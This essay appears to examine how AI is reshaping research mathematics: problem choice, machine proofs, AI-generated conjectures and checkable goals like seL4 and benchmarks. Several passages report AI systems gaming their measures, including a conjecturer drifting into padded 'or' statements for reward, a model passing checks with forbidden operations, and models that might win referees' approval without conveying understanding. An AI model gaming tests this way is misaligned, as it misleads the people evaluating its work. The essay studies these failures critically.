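Before most of the year's results appeared, mathematicians were already worried about who would make these choices. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University. Sixteen of them, including Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and Michael Harris, then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

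The drafters write that mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of "depth, difficulty, and significance" and have long set the direction of their own research. They name five threats to the discipline's values. Four concern trust and credit: plausible but wrong proofs, missing attribution, changed incentives, and results that companies announce by press release. The fifth, which bears directly on premise 5, is that as technology companies become more involved, people may prioritize questions because AI systems can handle them, even when experts would judge other questions deeper.

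According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, mathematicians pick questions that may lead to new techniques and ideas, whereas a company may prefer ones that show off its model, even if the answers have little effect on mathematics. Premise 5 would still be true if companies chose every statement for marketing, but there would be little reason to expect the research to be valuable.

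Some evidence supports the drafters' worry. Gemini's instructions for the OEIS list made suitability for AI an explicit criterion. FrontierMath Erdős includes only conjectures that people can state using Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them, which favours areas that Mathlib already covers well. In May 2026, Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field that connects many others. If funders and universities reward quick results, they may move people and money towards areas where AI does well.

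Mathematicians have long considered their chances of success when choosing problems. Hilbert wanted problems that were not completely out of reach, and supervisors don't usually give new students the hardest problem in the field. But a student who works on a manageable problem learns something even if the answer is dull, a benefit that may be missing when an AI system solves the same kind of problem.

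The bias towards certain areas may also fade as AI systems improve. OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems "across most areas of mathematics". If AI systems could handle nearly every problem, choosing only the problems they can handle would exclude very few. Who chooses would then matter more, because whoever ran the system could attempt almost any problem they liked.

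### What remains after Lean accepts a proof

Even solving a well-chosen problem may yield little of value if the answer only certifies that a statement is true. Most mathematicians who commented on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result accepted that it was correct, but in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they complained that they could not learn much from the 166-page paper. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very hard to get any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

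Readers need this information to use the ideas elsewhere. Tristan Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations would probably give mathematicians new tools for studying complicated fluid flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. Knowing only that a blowup can occur does not give an engineer these tools or models.

Other mathematicians were more enthusiastic. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society joined in "admiration and celebration" and called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics. It also credited the mathematicians whose strategy the solution followed, and criticised OpenAI's use of a model that other researchers can't access.

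A day later, on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint statement. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they described the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians as "severely misaligned" and wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Point.md's *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume*, a news report in Romanian, reports their explanation that mathematicians used to spend a long time discussing the solution to a famous problem, simplifying it and connecting it to earlier work, and that the ideas could then reach textbooks and other fields. The medallists fear that hurried announcements will disrupt this process, though they accept that AI can speed up research.

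For most of the history of mathematics, nobody could prove a famous conjecture without understanding it better than anyone had before, so a proof was excellent evidence of understanding. The mathematician Geordie Williamson said in a lecture reported in *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) that proof and understanding had slowly become less closely linked since the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. Collas connects this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI companies use solved conjectures to show how good their models are, so they have a reason to produce proofs whether or not anyone learns from them.

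In China Newsweek's *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), Stanislav Smirnov, one of the 25 signatories, recalled two friends telling him that mathematicians complaining about AI were like labourers complaining about excavators. He replied that the right comparison was an archaeological dig, where an excavator is faster but may destroy things that slower workers would have preserved. The analogy is imperfect, because a machine's proof doesn't destroy the ideas that a human proof might have contained, and anyone can still look for a better proof of the Navier–Stokes result. But fewer people may bother once the problem is officially solved, and Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that this is a real danger.

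In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress, Tao set out the remaining work in stages, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). First, someone has to find a proof and verify it, which AI does fairly well. People then have to explain the proof, and other mathematicians have to value it and want to use it, before it may become part of the standard theory in textbooks. Tao argued that the most valuable applications come only after this last stage, because engineers and physicists learn from textbooks rather than recent research papers. He added that much of AI's success in mathematics comes from centuries of such textbooks. On his account, much of the value comes after the first two stages, which are the ones the five-premise argument covers.

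### The advisory group's recommendations

After the dispute over Navier–Stokes, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided to form an independent group instead and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is part of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and has nine unpaid members, including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. It offers advice to any AI company but has no power over their decisions. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results at once.

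The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the group first recommended that companies not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models. The group feared a two-tier system in which the companies get far ahead of everyone else and mathematicians become alienated from their own subject. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that, for results companies do release, the group asked for details of the model, its instructions and the computing time, along with formal proofs where possible.

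OpenAI followed part of this advice. Along with the 722 manuscripts, it published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and figures on how many problems it had attempted, but it left out the prompts. The model was still internal. NPR reported that when OpenAI announced the group, it said the members would not be responsible for advising it on the pace of its own progress in mathematics.

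AGMAI did not endorse the results. It described their publication as a first step before the work of understanding them and adding them to mathematical knowledge. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, was much harsher. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it said in a statement two days after the release, and it called publishing so many files at once a demonstration of power. OpenAI decided which problems to attempt and when mathematicians would have to deal with the answers, so the complaint is fairer when applied to the agenda than to the answers themselves. Claiming that mathematicians didn't want the answers would be too broad, since people usually publish open problems hoping someone will solve them.

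### Machine proofs that people have understood

Critics were judging the Navier–Stokes paper within weeks of its release. People have also made sense of other machine proofs. In 1996 a program by William McCune solved the Robbins problem, a 1930s question about whether a short list of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Few people could find any meaning in the proof, which was a string of equations. Two years later Bernd Dahn published a revised version whose structure a human reader could follow.

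Bloom has begun similar work on the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved. The model disproved problem 1, which concerns sets whose subsets all have different sums, by constructing a sequence of matrices (square tables of numbers) whose determinants shrink towards zero. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in space. A matrix can describe a lattice, and its determinant is then the volume of one cell, so a reader can picture the cells shrinking. Bloom found this version more natural and published a detailed sketch of it.

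Reading a proof can also reveal more than Lean certified. Problem 74 concerns graphs in which every piece with n vertices needs only two colours after at most f(n) edges are deleted. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether such a graph could need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows, and suspected that it could. Astra's formal theorem is that for some slowly growing f, three colours are always enough, but it doesn't specify which f. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the argument itself appears to work when f grows about as fast as log n divided by log log n, which is a stronger result than the one Lean checked. They also think, after a first look, that Astra's six disproofs of this problem contain three different arguments. Lean's kernel checks only that each disproof is correct, so it took a person to see that some of them offer a second or third way of understanding the answer.

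Some machine proofs are easy for mathematicians to understand. When Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of Erdős problem 1196, the model solved it with a proof of less than a page. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years, starting from probability theory as Erdős had, but the model took a different approach. Jared Lichtman of Stanford called the result a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. People could also follow the unit distance disproof well enough to admire it. In OpenAI's announcement, which Physics World quotes, the number theorist Arul Shankar credited the model with original and ingenious ideas.

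These cases are evidence against the view that people can't learn anything from machine proofs. They are also the easier cases, because all of the arguments are short compared with the Navier–Stokes paper and tiny compared with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and because an expert thought the ones that needed rewriting were worth the time.

### Explanation as a further bounded task

A defender of the five-premise argument could reply that explaining a proof is also a task with an end, and that AI can do it too. François Charton of Axiom Math told Physics World that he sees translation between Lean and ordinary language as working in both directions, so a formal proof could become a sketch and a set of lemmas that a mathematician can work with. Success could be defined as, for example, two out of three expert referees accepting the explanation. First Proof already uses something similar,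 because its referees also judge the quality of the writing.

This reply works for a single explanation, but people now judge whether it succeeds, so premise 1 no longer applies. Referees may accept an explanation because it is pleasant to read, and a model trained to win their approval could learn to make readers feel that they understand even if they don't. A better test would be to have readers use the method on a related problem they hadn't seen. That is slower, and it still doesn't show whether the explanation describes the proof that Lean checked. The explanation in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper apparently doesn't.

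Testing explanations on people also requires many experts. At First Proof's rate of thirty referees for 39 submissions, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees, all of whom have other work. OpenAI has said it will pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding AI results, which should help. AI systems may also become good enough at judging explanations to do much of the refereeing, but Thurston's aim was human understanding, so people would still have to read the explanations that passed. People can't read them all, and choosing which of the 372 groups of results deserve attention takes the same kind of judgement as choosing which conjectures to prove.

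## Systems that choose their own lemmas and conjectures

Premise 5, that people supply the statements, was only half true of the OEIS conjectures, because people wrote them but Gemini picked which ones an agent would attempt. Other AI systems write statements themselves, some as steps toward a proof that a person asked for, some as practice for a prover, and some as proposals for new research. People decide much less of the agenda when a system proposes new research than when it looks for a useful lemma.

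### Lemmas and definitions inside one proof

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The statement does not show what a proof needs. In the 1840s mathematicians tried to factorise xⁿ + yⁿ using complex numbers, and found that the number systems this involves can lack unique factorisation. Among the numbers a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be factorised further. Ernst Kummer worked around this by defining a new concept, "ideal numbers", and proved the theorem for many exponents.

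*Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) credits Fermat's Last Theorem with starting the field of algebraic number theory. That slightly overstates the theorem's role, since Kummer cared at least as much about another problem, but proving the theorem certainly required the field. Andrew Wiles finished the proof in 1994 using elliptic curves and modular forms, which don't appear in the theorem's statement either.

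Claude has since formalised the theorem in Lean in eleven days, largely by itself, as Gangloff notes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026). The definitions and the route to the proof had already been published. An agent given only the statement in 1840 would have had to invent them. So premise 5 can't mean that people supply every intermediate statement.

Lean is not much help in deciding which lemmas are worth trying. When AlphaProof Nexus failed, its best attempts often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how easily this can happen:

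```lean
lemma halfway (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ k < n, (n - k).Prime ∧ (n + k).Prime := by
  sorry

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk, h₁, h₂⟩ := halfway n hn
  exact ⟨n - k, n + k, h₁, h₂, by omega⟩
```

A system trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture could propose the lemma that every n from 2 upwards is either prime or exactly halfway between two primes, as 10 is between 7 and 13. Adding the two primes gives 2n, so the conjecture follows from the lemma in two lines. But the lemma is exactly as hard to prove as the conjecture, because any two primes that add up to 2n are equally far from n, which makes the two statements equivalent. The file would still look nearly finished, with one `sorry` left in place of the lemma's proof.

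A useful lemma must be true, help prove the target, and be easier to prove than the target. Lean can check a proof of the lemma and the step from the lemma to the target, but it can't measure how hard the lemma is to prove. AlphaProof can sometimes disprove a lemma, which shows that the agent should drop it, but a true lemma that is far too hard to prove only produces another failure. Rating attempts with a second model didn't solve this problem. The failed attempts that Tsoukalas and colleagues examined were the ones this model had scored highest.

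If Lean accepts a proof of the theorem that people asked for, the lemmas were good enough, however strange they look. This is true even when people leave part of the statement open. For example, Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a proof that the error of a certain optimisation method shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. They let AlphaProof Nexus choose the schedule that controls the steps, and it found a new schedule together with the proof. The agent wrote part of the theorem, but the researchers had fixed what the schedule had to achieve.

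Premise 5 is therefore best read as a claim about targets. An agent working on a human conjecture can invent a thousand lemmas and still finish, but it's harder to say when an agent without a target has finished.

### Conjecturing programs before language models

AM, a program Douglas Lenat described in his 1976 thesis, started with basic ideas about sets and no target. It used 243 rules of thumb to form new concepts, collect examples and choose what to look at next. One rule was to examine extreme cases. After AM had formed the idea of counting a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few of them, and so to the primes. It then conjectured that every number factorises uniquely into primes, and also came across Goldbach's conjecture.

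In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued that Lenat's thesis didn't accurately describe the program. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of each discovery came from general rules and how much from code Lenat had written for the purpose. Lenat and John Seely Brown gave another reason for caution the same year, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM made new concepts by slightly changing short Lisp programs, and Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change often yields something meaningful. The further AM moved from its starting point, the less this helped. Lenat had also watched the program run and picked out the results worth reporting, which is a large part of a mathematician's work.

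Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, was narrower. It proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, or networks of points joined by lines. It discarded any inequality that failed for a graph in its collection, and later versions also discarded those that never improved on an earlier conjecture. Mathematicians took its conjectures seriously. Fan Chung proved an early one, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is at most the number of points in the largest set with no two joined. The AI system AlphaProof Nexus has now proved another, which Graffiti generated in 1996.

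Simon Colton's program HR, from around 2000, built concepts from simpler ones with a small set of production rules and used explicit formulas to identify the interesting ones. It produced the concept of a number whose count of divisors is one of its divisors, such as 12, which has six divisors. Colton called these refactorable numbers, then learned that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990.

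The Ramanujan Machine, from 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as e and π by calculating huge numbers of candidates and keeping those that match to many decimal places. One of its finds is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …))))

Stopping at the 8 already gives 3.78443, and the left side is 3.78442. A match like this is good evidence that a formula is true, but it doesn't explain why it is true or whether anyone should care. According to *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI*, if a machine produced a million relations, which of them deserved to be called conjectures would depend on their novelty, complexity and potential impact on mathematicians. A program can estimate novelty and complexity immediately, but any impact comes later.

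### Problems that a prover sets itself

More recent systems pose statements mainly as training problems. Minimo, by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues (2024), starts from axioms alone, while STP, by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma (2025), works in Lean. In both, a conjecturer proposes statements and a prover attempts them. The system favours statements that the prover can only just prove, so the problems get harder as the prover improves.

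Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a loop of this kind for much longer than earlier projects had. Their prover makes eight attempts at each invented problem. If s is the share that succeed, the basic reward for the conjecturer is

- 1 − s, if s is above 0 and the problem isn't among the easiest 30 per cent in its batch;
- 0 otherwise.

A problem that the prover solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 7/8, and one it never solves earns nothing.

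With only this reward for quality, the conjecturer drifted towards long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". These came to make up over 80 per cent of its problems, compared with under 10 per cent of the human-written ones, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, but the prover may have to find the one provable part among several that aren't. This makes it easy to produce problems that are both hard and provable. The prover ended up with more problems it could learn from, but solved fewer of the 3,323 problems the researchers wanted solved.

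To remedy this, Bailey and colleagues tied each invented problem to a particular unsolved target and added a judge model that scored how relevant and how cleanly worded the problem was. From fitted curves, they estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the targets with both remedies and 65.5 per cent without the judge. When they also removed the link to the targets, the invented problems gave no advantage over ordinary training. Most of the benefit thus came from the targets supplied by humans. The judge's standards also came partly from humans, because the researchers noted what was wrong with the invented problems during a long trial run and rewrote the judge's instructions until it gave those problems lower scores.

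In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network, with links between similar ones. They show that if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves at random from theorem to theorem is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. To counter the drift into artificially complex statements, they propose choosing diverse problems.

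The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) learns without any human problems. It starts with three axioms and modus ponens, which together generate the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Any theorem it proves becomes a goal for later practice. From time to time, it adds a fixed number of "useful" theorems to its available moves. A theorem counts as useful if it isn't a special case of another and the agent finds it hard to prove again. The agent estimates its chance of proving a theorem as (m + 1)/(n + 2) after m successes in n attempts, and adds the theorems with the lowest estimates first.

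The agent proved tens of thousands of theorems, including problems that people had written as a test. When the researchers gave some of these theorems to language models as lemmas, the models proved more. So a fixed formula can pick out useful lemmas, at least in this very simple logic, where a computer can in principle decide every statement. This may not carry over to richer mathematics, where a theorem can be hard for one prover merely because of that prover's weaknesses.

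### When a measure of interest rewards the trivial

HR's formulas are simple enough to try by hand. Two of them are

applicability = examples ÷ (examples + non-examples)

comprehensibility = 1 ÷ (number of steps used to build the concept)

A property scores higher on applicability if more known objects have it, and higher on comprehensibility if it is simpler. Suppose a program starts with the concepts of equality and divisibility, tests each concept on the numbers from 1 to 20, and adds its two scores.

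| Concept | How the program builds it | Examples up to 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| n equals n | Compare a number with itself | 20 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| n is even | Fix the divisor at 2 | 10 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| n is not 7 | Fix one side of an equality at 7, then negate | 19 | 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 |
| n is prime | Count the divisors, then require exactly two | 8 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |

The primes come last. A designer could exclude properties that every number has, but "n is not 7", "n is not 8" and similar properties would still score higher than the primes. Rewarding rare properties instead doesn't work either. If the first score becomes the share of non-examples, "n is 7" gets 0.95 + 1 = 1.95, and the primes get 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

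Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, used a language model to write and improve such measures. They scored each measure by using it to guide a program called FERMAT and counting how many items from a textbook-based list of 180 FERMAT rediscovered in a minute. Starting from basic arithmetic, FERMAT found about 4 items with random choices, 9 with the best of HR's measures, and 24 with the best measures that the language model had evolved. But even the best measures rated equality far too highly, so FERMAT produced many redundant or empty statements. The researchers also needed the textbook to tell good measures from bad ones, and no textbook exists for mathematics that nobody has done yet.

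Another popular idea is to divide the length or complexity of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests a ratio of this kind as a measure of importance, and *Compression is all you need* (2026) calls a similar one "interest". It captures something real, because a short claim that takes a great deal of proving is often a surprising one, and one version would give Fermat's Last Theorem a high score. But as Gangloff points out, a routine calculation can also need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. The statement "1000003 is prime" has 16 characters. The obvious proof divides the number by each of the 168 primes below 1,000, and at 25 characters per division this comes to 4,200 characters, or more than 260 times the length of the statement. Euclid's theorem,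 with a statement of about 30 characters and a proof of about 300, gets a ratio of 10. (A cleverer proof that 1000003 is prime would reduce the gap.)

Gangloff tested whether several measures pick out the same theorems that mathematicians do, using the 3,205 theorems that Mathlib's documentation lists as main results. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same field, the ratio of proof to statement identified the listed one 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A weighted combination of many features, such as how deep a chain of results the proof rests on, was right 78 per cent of the time, and adding a language model's assessment raised this to 81 per cent. The same weights worked about equally well for every field, which would be surprising if algebraists and probabilists had different tastes.

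So mathematicians' choices are partly predictable. But Gangloff's measure did much worse with machine-written statements. For each of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, a language model wrote duller relatives, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the measure put the real theorem first in 33 per cent of the groups, against 21 per cent by chance. The language model was not being optimised to beat the measure, but a conjecturer rewarded for high scores in effect would be, which is how the long "or" statements came about.

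### Conjectures meant for research

Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, gave agents one published paper each and asked for one new conjecture, with limits of an hour, 150 steps and $7. Some agents could work as they liked. Others had to draw a graph of how the theorems in related papers build on one another, noting what each theorem changed in the assumptions, conclusion or setting. One of the published papers was about how relabelling finitely many positions affects Wythoff Nim, a game in which players take counters from two piles. The unrestricted agent proposed a conjecture about relabelling a rectangle of positions in the same game. The agent with the graph proposed one that covers any finite relabelling in a family of such games.

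Three AI models compared the pairs of conjectures for 30 papers. They preferred the graph's conjectures in 50 cases and the others in 29, with 11 ties. An expert who didn't know which was which made the same comparison for 12 of their own papers and preferred the graph's 8 to 4. The models rated the graph's conjectures as more significant and more ambitious but considerably less plausible. This evidence is thin, because the models' overall preference could be due to chance if each paper counts only once. The safest conjectures tend to be the least interesting, and there is no formula for deciding how much plausibility to give up for significance.

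An agent can also replace its starting problem with one it formulates itself. In June 2026, the agent in *Moonshine* (2026) explored the Jacobian conjecture. It formulated a "Neural Jacobian Conjecture" about a class of neural networks and worked on that instead of trying to prove or disprove the original directly. A human researcher might well have done the same. The original conjecture turned out to be false a month later.

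### Does open-endedness return?

The case that it does goes like this:

- Every theorem suggests further statements, so there is no final conjecture.
- The worth of a conjecture depends partly on what people later do with it.
- A system can satisfy any fixed measure of worth without producing worthwhile mathematics.

A system that looks for worthwhile conjectures has either a goal it can never complete or one it can complete without giving people what they wanted.

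The claim that there is no final conjecture is hard to dispute, but the claim about later use is less secure. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), a paper on a conjecture-mining agent called HypothesiX, cites a standard for machine discovery under which a result should be important enough "to spark new research", which nobody can check when the result first appears. But Gangloff found that how often later theorems used a result didn't help predict which theorems mathematicians single out. For definitions, later use was the best predictor, and a definition's form was little help in predicting this in advance. However, a place in a list of main results isn't the same as lasting worth. If these findings hold, the argument is strongest for new concepts, such as Kummer's ideal numbers, and weaker for theorems stated with concepts that people already value.

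Nobody has proved that any fixed measure can go wrong, and the claim generalises from rather crude measures. A very good model of mathematicians' taste might hold up much better than HR's formulas. But taste changes as mathematics does, and Bailey and colleagues expect that on the hardest problems their judge would have to keep learning which problems are helpful. If people keep revising the measure, the objection to fixed measures no longer applies, but then no conjecture or list of conjectures satisfies the measure permanently, so the goal is open-ended again.

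The argument therefore succeeds against "find worthwhile conjectures" as a goal. It doesn't follow that anyone has to give a system that goal.

### Limiting each cycle

A researcher could instead give agents a finite task by asking for one conjecture and setting a limit, as Kambhamettu and colleagues did. Short cycles may even improve quality, since Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer collapsed into producing "or" statements only after about four million attempts.

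The drawback of limiting time and spending is that it favours ideas that produce results quickly. An hour and $7 may be enough to extend a known theorem to a larger family of games, but nobody would expect a new branch of number theory from them. A longer limit helps, but no one knows beforehand how long a new theory will take.

If a cycle takes an hour and a person looks at the results once a day, the system is idle for 23 hours out of 24. A program can remove this wait by starting each cycle from the results of the last one, much as Ota and colleagues' agent carries its library from one generation to the next. But the series could then continue indefinitely, so a limit on each cycle needs to be paired with either a limit on the total or a person who decides whether to continue.

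### Leaving the choice to people

The other reply is that machines can propose while people approve. This keeps premise 5 nearly intact, because nothing gets onto the agenda without a human decision, but the amount of reading is a problem. At the limits that Kambhamettu and colleagues set, a thousand agents could produce a thousand conjectures in an hour for at most $7,000. If a mathematician needed 15 minutes to assess each one, assessing them all would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

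People would probably ask a model to draw up a shortlist. When choosing between only two conjectures, the model judges agreed with the expert on 9 of 12 papers, which is encouraging but far from perfect. If a model cuts a thousand conjectures to twenty, the mathematician can reject any of the twenty but never sees the other 980. Reading a random sample of the rejected ones would help show, with little effort, what the model tends to miss.

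In training, people already no longer approve each problem a system invents. Bailey and colleagues' system ran for 200 rounds and, in each round, tried to invent a problem for every unsolved target. That makes well over a hundred thousand attempts, too many for a person to approve. This does little harm as long as the invented problems are only practice for human ones. Lemmas are similar, in that nobody individually approved the steps in 17 million lines of Lean.

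Competition matters less where the conjectures themselves are the product. A company gains little prestige by settling a question that no mathematician cares about, and mathematicians would also be the ones approving the list. Freiberger and Thomas report that Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said at the 2026 International Congress, "We don't just prove random stuff." He said that mathematicians prove things because they are interesting, and that they are interesting because they have a story.

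The pressure to drop human review would become much stronger if model judges agreed with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. Reviewers would seem to add only delay, and a company that skipped the review could announce its results weeks before a rival that didn't. Model judges may reach that level soon. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and is taking a break from mathematics to work at Google DeepMind, suggested in his medal lecture that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Even then, a judge that agrees with experts on this year's questions might stop agreeing with them when their interests change.

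If people stop reading the system's conjectures, they can still refuse to extend its computing budget. That would keep the search from continuing by default, though it wouldn't protect the quality of the mathematics.

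## Checkable goals outside pure mathematics

Pure mathematics is a small part of research, so the five-premise argument matters much more if other fields also have goals as exact as a theorem. Some parts of computer science do. Elsewhere, researchers have to rely on weaker checks, such as a score, a set of tests or an experiment.

### Proving that an operating system is correct

A program's behaviour follows from its code by exact rules, so people can prove theorems about it. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its C code always follows an abstract specification, a mathematical description of what each operation should do. Later work added proofs of security properties and, for some processors, extended the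 proof to the binary code that the machine runs.

The theorem covers every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to test. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that testing can reveal bugs, but only a proof can establish that there are none.

"No bugs" here means no departures from the specification, which could itself be wrong. The original proof, which covered the C code, also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The proof about binary code removes the need to trust the compiler, but the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the hardware and about 340 lines of assembly for ARM processors among the assumptions.

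In 2014 researchers showed that on many memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in the rows next to it, an effect called Rowhammer. On such a chip, a program might alter memory that seL4 forbids it to access. The theorem would still be true, because it assumes that memory keeps whatever the software last wrote there.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, more than most companies would pay for with ordinary software. Of those 20, 11 went to seL4 itself and the rest to tools and libraries. The proof has some 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

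AI is reducing the effort that verification takes, though it's hard to tell by how much. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, a paper from March 2026, describes giving Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a representative seL4 theorem that experts prove in three steps. Both models recognised the setting but misused `wp`, a tactic for reasoning about programs. Stronger models have appeared since, and Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that proof length alone is no longer much of an obstacle.

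Researchers now use seL4 to test AI provers. *PROMISE* (2026), for example, takes 223 theorems from the seL4 proofs. But proving a theorem from a finished project is easier than verifying a new kernel, because people have already written the specification and worked out which lemmas the proof needs. Even if AI made the proofs almost effortless, somebody would still have to decide what the kernel should do and check that the specification expresses it.

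### Objects that a program can test

In some mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object instead of a proof. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible ordered pairs of symbols exactly once. Nobody knows whether there are three Latin squares of order 10 that are all orthogonal to one another, but if someone found them, a short program could verify them in an instant.

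*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems with checks of this general kind. All but ten were unsolved. Some require an object with certain properties, and others one that beats a published record. If the checking program is correct, a pass on either kind proves that such an object exists.

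Most of the problems, however, ask for an exact formula for a number that people know only as a decimal. The program compares the formula's value with the known one, usually to 20 digits. For an integral that begins 1.77425, GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The two values agree to 140 digits. That is excellent evidence, but a close match can be a coincidence. The number e^(π√163), for instance, is less than a trillionth away from a whole number without being one. In the case of the integral there is also a derivation, which is what mathematicians would accept as a proof.

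A system can also get a match by breaking the rules, for example by typing in the decimal instead of finding a formula. One version of GPT 5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that matched the numbers but used forbidden operations. Wang and colleagues rely on a language model to catch such answers, and they acknowledge that it may miss loopholes or reject valid formulas. The best system solved 13 of the 113 problems, including six that were previously unsolved.

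These checks can accept a solution but not a proof that none exists. If the three Latin squares don't exist, no submission can pass. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems in July 2026, has the same limitation. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10 per cent of the problems are very likely unsolvable, and that the unsolvable share is probably below 40 per cent. Even a perfect system might therefore solve only 30 to 45 of the 50, and its score wouldn't show whether any solvable problems remained. FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of this uncertainty by accepting disproofs.

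The checking programs have also needed repairs. According to its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their checkers would not reliably recognise correct solutions. It later removed another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check.

One of the remaining problems asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can easily check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, though checking the matrix can't show how much the people contributed.

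Most research mathematics doesn't fit this format because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement.

### Scores that can always go higher

A program can often check whether an answer is acceptable and also measure how good it is. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that searches for better answers by rewriting computer programs. It keeps a collection of programs, and a language model changes some of the best. An evaluator, usually written by the user, then runs and scores each new program, and the next round starts from the high scorers. The programs are often search methods themselves, so a single call to the language model can lead to a search through millions of candidates.

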